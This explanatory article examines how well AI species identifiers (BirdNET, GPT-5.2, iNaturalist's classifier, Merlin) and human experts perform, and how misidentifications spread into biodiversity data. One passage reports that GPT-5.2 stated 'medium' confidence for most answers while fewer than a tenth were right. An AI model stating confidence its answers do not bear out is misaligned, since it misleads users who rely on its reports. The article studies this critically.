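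Some soundscapes are harder to classify than others. BirdNET's precision was lowest in wetlands, at 0.55, even though many wetland birds are widespread and well represented in sound libraries. The researchers suggest that too many birds call at once and that waterfowl, which court mostly by visual display, have less distinctive calls. The cause is less clear in Central and South America, where BirdNET has a category for 99% of the species but detected only 56% of them. This could reflect thin training data, crowded tropical soundscapes or both.

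A lack of experts could explain the missing categories, poor lists and sparse training data, since all of these depend on people who know the birds. But the study didn't count experts, and a region may instead lack recordings because nobody could afford recorders.

Another problem is that only one person annotated each site. If that person missed a faint call that BirdNET identified correctly, the study counted BirdNET as wrong. A region where skilled annotators are hard to find could therefore show lower precision even if the classifier worked just as well there. A second annotator at each site would have helped to measure this, but would have doubled the demand for experts.

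Birds are also among the easiest animals to find experts for. In Hungary, hundreds of people can identify the birds, but nobody can identify most of the flies. An equivalent test for flies or mites would be far harder to assemble, so the groups with the worst shortage of experts probably have the weakest evidence about how well classifiers perform.

### Mistakes that people don't notice

In May 2026, camera traps in the Montes de María, in northern Colombia, photographed a small mammal that the conservation group Sembrandopaz couldn't identify. The group told ChatGPT the country and described the animal's triangular face, posture and long horizontal tail. According to Paez Salamanca, ChatGPT suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon that lives between southern Mexico and Panama. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) reports that an expert,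 Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto, confirmed that the animal was a marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*.

Anyone with a range map could have noticed the error, though it took an expert to supply the right name. In the same project, ChatGPT gave a superseded name for a porcupine. That error would have been harder to catch because the old name fits the location and still appears in public sources, so a checker has to know about the recent taxonomic revision.

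These cases led Paez Salamanca to test GPT-5.2, no longer OpenAI's newest model, on 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrates, 2,000 each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. All the species occur in Colombia, although the photographs could come from anywhere in a species' range. The reference standard was the identification that iNaturalist users had agreed on. Within each group, every genus in an order had the same chance of selection, so that common, much-photographed animals would not dominate. Paez Salamanca told the model that the animal had been seen in Colombia and required a family, genus and species for every photograph. The model could give low confidence but could not decline to answer.

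GPT-5.2 named the exact species in 948 cases, or 9.5%. The share was 18.9% for reptiles, 17.2% for mammals, 4.5% for birds, 4.0% for fishes and 2.6% for amphibians. This is a stress test. Accuracy on a typical Colombian wildlife photograph would probably be higher, because people mostly photograph common species. A tool that could give a broader answer, such as "some kind of tree frog", would also make fewer outright mistakes.

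GPT-5.2's stated confidence gave users little help. The model chose "medium" for 8,357 of its 10,000 answers, but only 948 of the 10,000 were right, so at least 88% of the medium-confidence answers were wrong. Katie Murray, quoted in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, warns that wildlife identification tools can seem very confident even when they work badly.

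Accuracy generally rose with the number of public photographs of a species, and it was lower for recently described species. When the analysis included both factors, each mattered for mammals and reptiles, only the number of photographs clearly mattered for birds and fishes, and neither clearly mattered for amphibians. Claude and Gemini models showed similar general patterns. The paper's accuracy estimates for the least-photographed species are less convincing. They range from 6% to 12% for most groups but reach 41% for mammals, and 41% is higher than the overall accuracy for four of the five groups. That is hard to reconcile with accuracy rising with the number of photographs, so the raw percentages are a better guide.

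In the median fish family, 18.8% of the wrong answers named something that wasn't a fish. Mammal errors were closer, and in the median mammal family 31.2% of the wrong answers got the family right. Paez Salamanca treats close errors as less severe because an expert may be able to correct them during review. Where there is no expert, close errors may be more severe, because a volunteer will probably notice that a catfish isn't a lizard but may well accept the wrong species of opossum.

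Like the BirdNET study, this test did not measure the number of experts. A species may have few photographs because it is nocturnal or lives underground, even if many people could identify it. But the test does show that a general-purpose model often fails on the species for which a second opinion is hardest to get.

### How wrong names spread into maps and management

Ecologists worried about this long before they had modern classifiers. Bortolus (2008), in *Error Cascades in the Biological Sciences*, argues that small taxonomic mistakes grow as they spread, because other disciplines use ecological studies as their baseline. A wrong name on a list can affect how people understand an ecosystem, or even the efficiency of health care programmes. In a later preprint, Meyer and Stropp similarly complain that ecologists and conservationists still overlook uncertainty about species boundaries.

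Costa, Foody and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Species Misidentification on Species Distribution Modeling with Presence-Only Data*, measured one step of such a cascade. A species distribution model relates the places where people have recorded a species to conditions such as rainfall and temperature, then predicts where else the species could live. The researchers modelled *Cyathea cooperi*, an invasive tree fern on the Azorean island of São Miguel. In samples of 200 records, they replaced some with records of *Cyathea medullaris*, a similar fern found mainly at high altitude.

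| Wrong records out of 200 | Share of the island where the prediction changed significantly |
|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 1% |
| 8 (4%) | 24% |
| 32 (16%) | 77% |

The predicted range of the invasive fern shrank and moved towards the places where the other fern grows. So did the top tenth of locations, which a manager might search first. The exact percentages apply only to these two ferns, and the researchers had to assume that the original field identifications were right. But they found similar effects with simulated species, for which they knew the truth, and the effects were larger when the two species' preferred conditions differed more.

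The researchers also calculated the AUC, a standard check that would have missed most of this. The AUC is roughly the chance that a model gives a higher score to a place where the species occurs than to one where it doesn't. It barely changed until 16% of the records were wrong, and in some scenarios it showed no clear change even then. The test data in these simulations were correct, so the problem was that the AUC was too coarse to detect the change.

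Costa and colleagues studied only systematic errors, in which people always mistake one species for another. A classifier that lacks a category for a species may well make this kind of error at every site, for as long as people use it. Volunteers with different training would probably make more varied mistakes. The experiment didn't involve a classifier, but it suggests that auditors should record which species a classifier confuses as well as how often it is wrong.

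Wrong names have also affected practical decisions. People restoring marshes in San Francisco Bay planted a cordgrass from Humboldt Bay, further north in California. Spicher and Josselyn explain that botanists had classified the Humboldt Bay plants as the native *Spartina foliosa*, but they were actually *Spartina densiflora*, an introduced species, which then spread beyond the planting sites. Costa and colleagues recount that people confused the white marlin with the roundscale spearfish for so long that fisheries managers unknowingly assessed the two as one species.

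### What direct evidence would look like

The most direct test would compare the quality of checking before and after a group of organisms loses its specialists. Outside experts would re-identify a random sample of records from each period, without seeing the accepted names, and calculate the share of accepted names that were wrong. The same experts would do this for a similar group that kept its specialists, because cameras, classifiers and the mix of species also change over time. The estimated effect of the loss would be:

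effect = (error after − error before, in the group that lost its specialists) − (error after − error before, in the group that kept them)

Suppose the share of wrong names rises from 5% to 14% for flies, which lost their specialist, and from 5% to 8% for beetles, which kept theirs. The estimated effect of losing the specialist is 9 − 3 = 6 percentage points. If both shares had risen by the same amount, the loss of the specialist would not explain the increase.

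An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could mix known errors into a batch of classifier identifications, give it to several teams, some with a specialist in the taxonomic group and some without, and count the errors each team catches. This would test whether people notice mistakes, but it would not reveal labels that the whole field has wrong.

Funosas and colleagues, Paez Salamanca, Costa and colleagues, and Calbet make neither comparison. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* warns that declining field experience means accurate validation "is not guaranteed", which is also a judgement about risk. The separate steps have better support: classifiers do worse where labelled data are thin, experts catch some errors that others miss, and a few wrong names can change a map. Any estimate of how much worse checking gets when a specialist retires or dies is still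 an inference from those steps.

Hungary would be a natural place to measure how losing expertise affects labels. László Papp's death in 2021 gives a clear date for the loss of expertise on flies, and other insect groups there still have several specialists. The comparison would need specimens or good photographs from before and after his death, and fly specialists from abroad with time to re-identify them.

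## iNaturalist and eBird: when machine suggestions exceed the people who can check them

iNaturalist already does part of what such a test would need. Every so often its staff draw a random sample of observations and ask experienced users to identify them again. The latest round ran in 2026. In figures from 2025 for the observations that the site calls Research Grade, validators found 1% wrong and could not settle another 8%, according to Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*. In the first round, in January 2024, 2% were wrong and 3% uncertain, as reported in iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* Between January 2024 and the 2025 figures, the share of known errors fell, while the share that nobody could settle more than doubled.

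### How a photograph becomes a Research Grade record

A user who uploads a photograph or sound recording can accept one of the classifier's suggestions, type a different name or leave the name blank. Other users then add their own identifications. They don't need any qualifications, and an expert's identification counts no more than a beginner's.

An observation normally becomes Research Grade when it has at least two identifications and more than two thirds of them agree on the species. Two out of two is enough, as is three out of four, but two out of three isn't. The person who took the photograph counts as one of the two. If W people have given the same wrong name, the number of people who give the right one, C, has to satisfy:

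C / (C + W) > 2/3, which means C > 2W

It therefore takes three correct identifications to outvote one wrong one, and five to outvote two. A beginner and a friend can create an error in seconds that five knowledgeable people must find and correct. A single dissenter can remove the Research Grade status, but the observation then usually stays under a broader name, such as the genus. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a thread on iNaturalist's forum, one identifier pointed to a collection of more than half a million observations that need attention because of such disagreements, though some of them are junk. Errors are fixed fastest when the people who made them withdraw their identifications, but many of those people no longer use the site.

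Every week, iNaturalist exports Research Grade observations with suitable licences to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a public database from which researchers download species records. The next export includes any later corrections, but datasets already downloaded keep the errors. Callaghan and colleagues report that public participation platforms supply at least 80% of recent contributions to GBIF, and that the number of publications using iNaturalist data has grown tenfold in five years.

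The same observations help train the next classifier. Developers add a species once it has around 100 photographs and 60 observations, and they release a new model every month or two. They sometimes remove a species when users correct so many misidentifications that too few examples remain. According to loarie, the model covered about 55,000 taxa in 2022 and twice as many at the start of 2026.

### The accuracy experiments

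iNaturalist published its method before the first round. For each observation in the random sample, staff look for up to five validators who have made at least three "improving" identifications of the same species or group. An improving identification is the first to propose a name that other users later support. Validators give the most precise name they can. The same name or a more precise one counts as agreement, while a conflicting name makes the observation incorrect. If the validator gives only a broader name, without rejecting the existing one, the observation counts as uncertain.

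| Round | Observations sampled | Where validators had made their earlier identifications | Research Grade correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| 0.2, February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| 0.3, March 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| 0.4, May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country where possible | 95% |

In round 0.2, iNaturalist also estimated that 79% of "Needs ID" observations, which still lack the agreement needed for Research Grade, were correct. That is 18 percentage points lower than the estimate for Research Grade observations. The difference suggests that the consensus rule keeps many errors out of the exported data, but part of the gap must exist because easy species reach agreement sooner.

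The uncertain cases need care because iNaturalist's headline figure counts only observations that validators confirmed. In round 0.1, the 534 Research Grade observations included 13 incorrect and 14 uncertain ones. For seven of the 14, validators could confirm only a broader group. Validators disagreed about four, and for three the staff either found no suitable validator or got no reply. Some of the 14 were probably right, so the accuracy lies between two bounds:

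share correct ≤ accuracy ≤ share correct + share uncertain

This gives bounds of 95% to 98% for round 0.1 and 91% to 99% for the 2025 figures. The bounds also depend on how many people respond. Partway through the first round, when validators had checked 68% of the whole sample, the bounds ran from about 60% to 98%.

Uncertain cases may increase because validators have received organisms they don't know, rather than because the identifications have become worse. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a forum thread about the 2026 round, a user from Tasmania describes being asked to identify plants from all over Australia. Another Tasmanian explains why the method of selecting validators goes wrong. Some genera have only a few species on the island, so local users identify them easily and appear to be experts. Identifiers on the mainland have more species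 to tell apart, so they may be more skilled but look less confident.

The standard of certainty has also varied. Before the first round, iNaturalist advised validators to give the most precise name they thought 99.99% likely to be right. Two weeks later, its rule of thumb was about 99%. A validator who follows the stricter rule will more often name only the genus.

The user who started *Accuracy Experiment*, a 2026 forum thread, noticed that the newer of the 10,000 observations sampled in round 0.6 were more often incorrect or uncertain. More people now photograph difficult groups and poorly documented regions, which could explain the pattern. But these results all came from one round, and other users pointed out that older observations have had longer to be corrected. The sample also included only 24 observations from 2015, 45 from 2016 and about five weeks' worth from 2026. One user considered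 the results from 2017 to 2024 roughly flat. Another suggested a fairer test that would compare observations from different years at the same age, such as one year old.

An average for the whole site is also a poor guide to accuracy in difficult groups, because common, easily recognised species such as mallards and monarch butterflies dominate it. In the first 10,000-observation round, iNaturalist (2024) estimated the accuracy for common European fungi at only 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 91%. After four rounds, validators had assessed 22,000 observations, 12,464 of them Research Grade. According to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024), this was still too few to judge any of the rare groups, because a random sample contains so few of them. The first two rounds together included only five Research Grade observations of rarer African insects.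 Three were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy between 15% and 95%.

### When suggestions become test answers

A test can't reveal a mistake that appears in both the training and the test labels, as with the two copepods that biologists recorded under one name. On iNaturalist, such a mistake can start with the classifier. Suppose it misidentifies a hoverfly as a similar species, a beginner accepts the suggestion and a second user agrees. The photograph is now Research Grade, so it can help train the next model, and another photograph with the same history can end up in the test set. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a forum discussion, confirms that the tests compare the model's answers with the site's own identifications, not with an expert standard.

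The accuracy experiments put a limit on how far this could distort the score. Whether the model agrees with the label and whether it is right can differ only when the label is wrong. Therefore:

|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ share of wrong labels

If 2% of the labels in a test are wrong, the measured accuracy can be off by at most two percentage points. With the 2025 figures, the limit is between one and nine points, depending on how many of the uncertain labels are wrong. The error is probably small for mallards, but for common European fungi it could be as much as 19 points, which would be a serious problem.

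These limits depend on the validators being right, and the validators are not fully independent of the classifier. They can see the existing identifications, and they qualify through their record on the site, which includes names they gave to their own photographs. One user in the third round, who received a *Diplotaxis* beetle to check, had identified only three of these beetles, all in their own photographs and all by accepting the classifier's suggestions. The user said they could not really verify the names. Another user worried about species that overconfident identifiers routinely get wrong. Validators must have already used the name being checked, so the people who qualify could be the ones who spread the mistake.

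iNaturalist's staff replied to similar criticism that a blind test would be necessary to measure the validators' skill but not the accuracy of the observations, provided that the validators are qualified. A user added that taxonomists in museums also see the earlier labels on specimens. A museum taxonomist, however, can put the specimen under a microscope, while a validator often has only a photograph that may not show the diagnostic characters. Staff also argued that validators' mistakes could lower the measured accuracy as easily as raise it. That seems doubtful when an existing name is on the screen and agreeing with it takes one click.

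A commenter on the first round proposed an experiment that could settle this. One group would identify a set of difficult species without seeing earlier identifications or machine suggestions, while another would see both. If the second group gave the wrong names it had been shown more often than the first group did, the difference would measure the bias.

Agreement can be weak evidence even without a classifier. In *Blog Post Discussion*, an experienced identifier complains that observers click "agree" to say thank you, so many Research Grade observations rest on one serious opinion. Before the first accuracy experiment, another user guessed that 80% to 90% of wrong Research Grade species names arose when observers confirmed a name they couldn't have worked out themselves. Nobody has tested that guess, and counting accepted suggestions wouldn't settle it, because experienced identifiers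 also pick names from the list to save typing.

The tests also leave out the observations on which people haven't agreed. A user in *Computer vision performance summary data* gave older figures in which about 10 million of 20 million insect observations were Research Grade, compared with 10.2 million of 10.8 million bird observations. A test on Research Grade photographs thus covered 94% of the bird records but only half of the insect records, probably the half that was easier to identify.

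Retraining can remove errors instead of spreading them if someone who knows the group corrects the records first. A participant in *Identifications taking longer?* describes periodically going back to a couple of genera to fix misidentifications that came from the classifier. Software can help find misidentified records. When iNaturalist sent a dragonfly specialist the 223 records ranked as most unusual by its location model, 88% were misidentified.

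### More uploads than identifiers can handle

Campbell and colleagues (2023) found in *Identifying the identifiers* that identifications on iNaturalist had kept pace with the growth in uploads, thanks to a small group of very active specialists. The site therefore depends on a few people, while the volume of data has grown by an average of 50% a year over the past decade.

More recent numbers are less reassuring, although they come from one forum user's reading of the site's statistics. In *Blog Post Discussion*, in early 2026, this user counted 33 million observations as "Needs ID at Genus", including 13 million plants, 11 million insects and 4 million fungi. The user also estimated that about 800,000 observations are uploaded and about 400,000 gain a community identification, but didn't say over what period. If the 400,000 includes older observations, the backlog grows by about 400,000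 each period. If it includes only new uploads, the backlog grows more slowly, because users are identifying older observations too.

If the accuracy measured in round 0.2 holds, about four in five waiting observations already have the right name. The same user, who works on southern African plants, pointed out that 60% of the observations in an African flora project had reached Research Grade, and credited the many good botanists who work on them quietly.

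In December 2025, iNaturalist surveyed people who had each made at least 2,000 identifications, and nearly 2,500 responded. The WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* (2026) summarises the results. The most common motive, with 1,522 votes, was to learn and become a better naturalist, followed by ensuring accurate data and giving something back. Most respondents enjoyed the work, and the most common rating was 8 out of 10.

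Respondents' biggest difficulty was poor evidence, such as blurry photographs. More specialists wouldn't help much with those, so part of the backlog may never clear. Respondents also felt overwhelmed by the number of observations and said there were too few active identifiers. Some resented the time it takes to correct the classifier's wrong suggestions.

The survey probably understates what drives people away, because those who had given up were less likely to answer. One person in the forum discussion had cut identification to a minimum out of frustration with beginners who get Research Grade by agreeing to the first species name they see. Several others said the list of difficulties left out their main one, the flood of notifications. This affects prolific identifiers most, because every identification they make can bring more notifications.

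The survey also seemed to show that fewer new identifiers were joining. One user in *Blog Post Discussion* read the results as showing that about 230 respondents had joined in each year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. The same user noted that the drop might only reflect the time it takes to qualify. At five identifications a day, a person needs 400 days to reach the required 2,000, so nobody who joined in 2025 and worked at that pace could have taken part. iNaturalist could check whether recruitment has really fallen by counting how many people from each year's intake reached 2,000 identifications within 12 months of joining.

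A moth identifier in the accuracy discussion reports that several well-known specialists have joined iNaturalist in recent years, including some who have published checklists. iNaturalist has also tried to recruit identifiers. Its first "ID-a-thon", from 15 December 2025 to 15 January 2026, began by asking people to sort completely unnamed observations into broad groups such as plants, insects and fungi. A forum user said that 5,000 people made their first identification during the event. This sorting saves specialists time, but someone who can recognise a fly still can't tell which of several thousand species it is. In December 2025 staff also released a demonstration of a tool for "scaling identification expertise" (iNaturalist, 2026).

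### eBird's reviewers and Merlin

eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's database of bird sightings, can't rely on the same kind of consensus. Many of its records have no photograph or recording, so other users have nothing to identify. Instead, eBird compares each report with a filter, a list of the highest count of each species that would be unremarkable in that region at that time of year. For a species that shouldn't be there at all, the limit is zero. If a birder enters a higher number, eBird asks for details and flags the record for a volunteer reviewer who knows the local birds.

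The reviewer reads the description, looks at any photographs and may write to the observer. If the evidence is too weak, the bird stays on the observer's personal list but doesn't appear in the public maps or the data that researchers normally use. Experts therefore spend their limited time on the most surprising reports and leave most of the others unchecked.

Reviewers have reported more flagged records since Merlin gained its Sound ID feature in 2021, because some people enter every species the app displays without finding or recognising the bird themselves. More birders also use eBird now, so a rise in the total doesn't by itself show that reports have become less reliable. Comparing the share of reports that reviewers flag among people who used Merlin and people who didn't would provide better evidence.

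Flagged records also exclude the errors that the system missed. Merlin takes location and date into account, so many of its wrong identifications will be of species common in the area. A mockingbird that imitates a common local species could lead Merlin to report that species, and a count of one would pass the filter, so no reviewer would see the record. Without a recording, nobody could check it later.

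Cornell has since used Merlin to help with reviewing as well. Its photo classifier compares uploaded pictures with the species names observers gave them, and a mismatch can alert people to a possible error. This is particularly useful for catching slips, such as choosing the wrong name from a list, because they are unrelated to the classifier's errors. It works less well if the observer got the name from Merlin, since a similar model will probably give the same answer for the same photograph.

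## How accurate the human checkers are

eBird's reviewers, iNaturalist's validators and the ornithologists who tested BirdNET all supplied the names that counted as correct. People make identification mistakes too, and few researchers have measured how many. *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs* points out that studies of volunteers usually grade them against an expert and assume that the expert is right.

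### Specialists who disagree with themselves

Culverhouse, MacLeod and colleagues, in *Is the Consistency of Expert-Level Taxonomic Identifications a Significant Source of Error*, describe a test of zooplankton experts at six marine laboratories. The experts identified and counted more than 700 animals from six samples, then repeated the same samples on another day. A third of them had low consistency scores, and one in five returned counts that varied by more than 10%. Over 83% of the variation came from individuals giving different answers on the two days, rather than from experts disagreeing with each other. Culverhouse and colleagues think that experts will stay consistent only if they have modest workloads, protection from fatigue, continued training and colleagues to discuss difficult specimens with.

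Culverhouse tested experts on dinoflagellates, single-celled plankton that include the causes of some toxic blooms. *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016) reports that these experts were right 72% of the time, ranging from 38% to 95% depending on the species. Trained people gave a specimen the same name again in 67% to 83% of cases, and consensus between people was only 43%. Specialists who routinely made a particular distinction were more accurate, at 84% to 95%. Experts with field experience repeated their own answers 97% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had learned from books, but the answers they repeated included wrong ones.

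Austen and colleagues tested seven experts, recruited through a conservation organisation, and 40 non-experts, half of whom had a background in conservation. Each person looked at 20 pairs of bumblebee drawings from two field guides and decided whether each pair showed the same species, with "don't know" as a third option. They went through the set three times.

On average, the experts could name about 21 species of bumblebee from memory, and the non-experts fewer than one. Yet the experts matched only 56% of the pairs correctly, and the averages for all the groups lay between 54% and 57%. The experts answered "don't know" more often, 11% of the time. When they did give an answer, they were right 63% of the time, compared with about 57% for the non-experts with a conservation background. With only seven experts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

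This result doesn't mean that bumblebee experts misname nearly half the bees they see, because in the experiment they had no live bee, no specimen to turn over and no location, and two artists may draw the same species differently. But it does show that experts can lose much of their advantage when the evidence is poor. An iNaturalist validator who has only one photograph of a bee's back is in a similar position.

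### Audits of river samples

Water authorities judge the health of rivers partly from the insects, snails, worms and other small animals that live in them. In 2006 the German state of Hesse hired seven commercial laboratories to collect 414 samples and identify the animals. Haase, Pauls and colleagues audited 50 randomly chosen samples (*First audit of macroinvertebrate samples from an EU Water Framework Directive monitoring*, 2010).

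The laboratories had kept up to five specimens of each taxon. Specialists identified these again without seeing the laboratories' identifications, and the two sets of identifications differed for an average of 33.8% of the taxa. The average for individual laboratories ranged from 15.8% to 44.5%.

Haase and colleagues call these "differences" because they don't assume the auditors were right. Some arose because a laboratory had kept no specimen, or because the specimen lacked a body part the auditor needed to see. But laboratories may have kept their clearest specimens, which would make the true disagreement larger than the audit found.

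The auditors also searched the leftover debris and found that the laboratories had missed 29% of the animals and about a fifth of the taxa. Re-identifying the kept specimens could not have revealed this, just as checking the clips a classifier reports as Redwing can't reveal the Redwings it missed.

Sorting and identification together changed the final quality class of eight of the 50 samples (16%). With only 50 samples, the rate across all 414 could plausibly be between 8% and 29%. The class helps determine which rivers need restoration, which costs an estimated €400,000 per kilometre.

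Analysts and auditors were no more likely to disagree on taxa with a reputation for being difficult than on easy ones. Haase and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to animals they think they know. If so, some errors come from carelessness, which audits can reduce. When Britain introduced routine audits of river samples, differences between analysts and auditors were large in the first year and fell rapidly in the second. Haase and colleagues recommend such audits, along with formal training and professional certification.

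American monitoring programmes express the disagreement in a sample as a single number, percent taxonomic disagreement (PTD):

PTD = (1 − animals on which both taxonomists agree / animals in the larger of the two counts) × 100

A common acceptance limit for percent taxonomic disagreement (PTD) is 15%. If one taxonomist counts 500 animals, the other counts 490 and they agree on 410, the PTD is 18% and the sample fails. In an earlier check by James Stribling's team, independent taxonomists re-identified 74 samples. The mean PTD was about 21%, and 71% of the samples failed the programme's limit. The two sides then discussed their differences in conference calls and corrected some of their procedures. Afterwards, the mean fell to 14% and the failure rate to 27%.

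Some of that improvement may not reflect greater accuracy, because two taxonomists who discuss their identifications can agree on the same wrong name. PTD also depends on how precisely the animals must be identified. In Greece's national monitoring programme, where taxonomists mostly identified animals only to family, mean PTD was 5.75% in the first phase and 1.86% in the second.

Stribling and Leppo (2020), in *Relationship of taxonomic error to frequency of observation*, later pooled 914 re-identified samples from ten American programmes to find out which animals cause the disagreement. For each of 1,003 taxa they compared the total counts of the original taxonomists (A) and the checkers (B):

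relative percent difference = |A − B| / ((A + B) / 2) × 100

For the clam *Sphaerium*, the two sides' counts were 460 and 114, a difference of 121%. The difference reaches its maximum of 200% when one side reports a taxon and the other never does. Stribling and Leppo classed 242 taxa (24%) as both rare and unreliably identified. Another 606 were also rare, but the two sides largely agreed on them.

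The measure is crude for the rarest taxa, since disagreement over a single specimen can produce the maximum of 200%. It can also miss errors that cancel out. If a taxonomist swaps the names of ten mayflies from one taxon and ten from another, both totals stay the same. Even so, the animals that auditors most need to check carefully are likely to be among the rare ones, which a second taxonomist often identifies differently.

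Proficiency tests measure accuracy more directly by giving analysts specimens or pictures that the organisers have already identified. In a 2015 exercise for people who count harmful algae, 77% of analysts scored over 90% on an online quiz and another 21% scored above 80%. These scores are much higher than those in the dinoflagellate experiment, but a quiz usually contains organisms that somebody could identify with confidence, while routine samples also contain ones that are harder to identify.

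### People and classifiers on the same material

*Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2018) describes a contest between 19 automated systems and nine expert botanists. The organisers chose 75 plants in France, many from groups that people often confuse, and other experts identified the plants in the field. Contestants saw one to five photographs of each plant because the organisers held back the rest. The botanists could consult any books.

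| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine botanists | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| 19 systems | 32% | 64% | 84% |

The best system beat five of the nine botanists. This result is long out of date as a measure of what machines can do. The best score had risen from 73% to 84% in about a year, and the organisers already expected machines to compete with the top three botanists in the next round. The spread among the botanists is still relevant, because a programme that picked one of them at random to audit the best system would probably have picked someone less accurate than the system.

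An expert's accuracy also depends on what the expert can examine. Valan, Makonyi and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Taxonomic Identification of Insects with Expert-Level Accuracy Using Effective Feature Transfer*, trained a classifier on 339 photographs of three closely related beetle species. Team member Dominik Vondráček, who had worked on these beetles for eight years, had identified the photographed specimens by examining them, using where they were collected as extra evidence. Vondráček then identified 95% of them correctly from the photographs alone, which showed only their backs, although it helped that some of the specimens were familiar. The classifier scored 97%.

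The classifier identified beetles more accurately than Vondráček did from photographs, but the reference standard was the names Vondráček gave after examining the beetles themselves. If the team had used the photograph-based names as the standard, they would have marked some of the classifier's correct answers wrong.

In another comparison, 26 people, most with some training in entomology, practised telling apart the larvae of two similar stonefly species on 50 pictures of each, and still got 22% wrong. With so little practice, their results tell us little about stonefly specialists. Valan and colleagues' classifier got fewer than 1% of the photographs of those species wrong, although its training data often included other pictures of the same insects. When the team kept all of each insect's pictures in either the training set or the test set, accuracy across all nine species in the dataset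 was still 98.6%.

Museum labels also had errors. After the experiments, the team discovered that contributing experts had misclassified seven of 2,936 beetle photographs. The classifier had put four of those seven in the right family.

People did better than Merlin outdoors. Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* describes 144 counts in 2023 in which a person and Merlin surveyed the same birds. People had only modestly higher precision (92%, against 86% for Merlin), but they made 382 detections to Merlin's 222, so comparing precision alone would have hidden most of the difference. Each correctly identified species that the other missed, eight for people and four for Merlin.

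Merlin wasn't consistent either. When the researchers ran it on two devices at once, the species lists differed in 57% of counts, perhaps because the devices had different microphones or positions. Goodman suggests using Merlin as a second observer and having a person settle disagreements. That makes sense if the person is usually right when the two differ, which depends on how accurate each is.

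### Correcting an audit for the expert's errors

Suppose a classifier names 95% of photographs correctly and an expert names 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. For 1,000 photographs, we would expect:

| Classifier | Expert | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 |
| Right | Wrong | 95 |
| Wrong | Right | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

With many species to choose from, two wrong answers will rarely be the same, so the classifier and the expert agree on about 85.5% of the photographs. An auditor who treats the expert as infallible will report the classifier's accuracy as 85.5%, almost ten points too low. The classifier is right in 95 of the 145 disagreements, or 66%. If the programme always adopted the expert's answer, the accuracy of its records would fall from 95% to 90%.

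The auditor can correct the estimate by dividing by the expert's accuracy:

classifier's accuracy ≈ agreement / expert's accuracy = 0.855 / 0.90 = 0.95

Estimating the classifier's accuracy from an expert's checks requires a reliable estimate of the expert's own accuracy on the same kind of material. From the same results, an auditor who believed the expert was right 95% of the time would estimate the classifier's accuracy at 90%, and one who believed 86% would estimate it at 99%. Measuring the expert's accuracy takes a better standard, such as specimens that specialists have examined closely.

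Simple division fails when there are only two possible answers, because two wrong answers are then always the same. For example, an expert may listen to clips that a classifier reported as Redwing and answer yes or no. Let p be the true share of Redwings among them, the classifier's precision. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real Redwings that the expert accepts, and specificity (Sp) is the share of other clips that the expert rejects. The share that the expert confirms, c, includes some mistakes:

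c = p · Se + (1 − p) · (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (c + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If an expert with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% confirms 73% of the clips that a classifier labelled as Redwing, the classifier's precision is (0.73 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.80. The raw 73% is too low because the expert wrongly rejected more clips than they wrongly accepted.

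Both corrections assume that the expert's errors are independent of the classifier's. This is often untrue, because a blurred photograph or a pair of look-alike species can mislead both. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 200 of 1,000 photographs and an expert is wrong on 100. Both are wrong on 60 of the photographs, and each time they give the same wrong name. They therefore agree on 760 right answers and 60 wrong ones, or 82% of the photographs. Dividing by the expert's accuracy of 90% gives an estimate of 91%, which is much further from the classifier's true accuracy of 80% than the uncorrected 82%.

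The Rogan–Gladen formula has the same weakness. Clips that a classifier mistakes for a Redwing probably sound more like one than most clips do, so the expert may reject only 70% of them, even if they rejected 95% of non-Redwing clips in an earlier test on ordinary recordings. If the classifier's true precision were 80%, the expert would confirm 78% of its reports. An auditor who corrected that figure using the old specificity of 95% would estimate the precision at 86%.

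Experts who see the classifier's answer and defer to it add to the errors the two share. Hiding the answer prevents this, but both can still misidentify the same blurred photograph. To estimate how many errors they share, auditors need some items with a reference standard more reliable than either the expert or the classifier.

### Combining several imperfect annotators

Programmes often ask several people about the same item and take a majority vote, which treats everyone as equally reliable. In *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies*, Wang, Lauha and Dunson (2024) developed a statistical model that also estimates each person's reliability. They tested it on 3,997 ten-second clips from a Finnish website where 46 birders had listed the species they could hear. The birders annotated an average of about 129 clips each, or roughly one and a half birders per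 clip.

In its basic form, the model gives each birder a probability of reporting a species that is present and a much smaller probability of reporting one that is absent. It also estimates how common each species is, o. For a particular species and clip, let L₁ be the probability of the birders' answers if the species is present and L₀ their probability if it is absent. Then:

P(present) = o · L₁ / (o · L₁ + (1 − o) · L₀)

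A species might occur in 2% of clips, and birders might report it 90% of the time when it is present and 0.5% of the time when it is absent, which is close to what Wang and colleagues assumed at the start. If one birder reports the species, the probability that it is there is 79%. If a second birder also reports it, the probability rises to 99.8%, but if the second doesn't, it falls to 27%.

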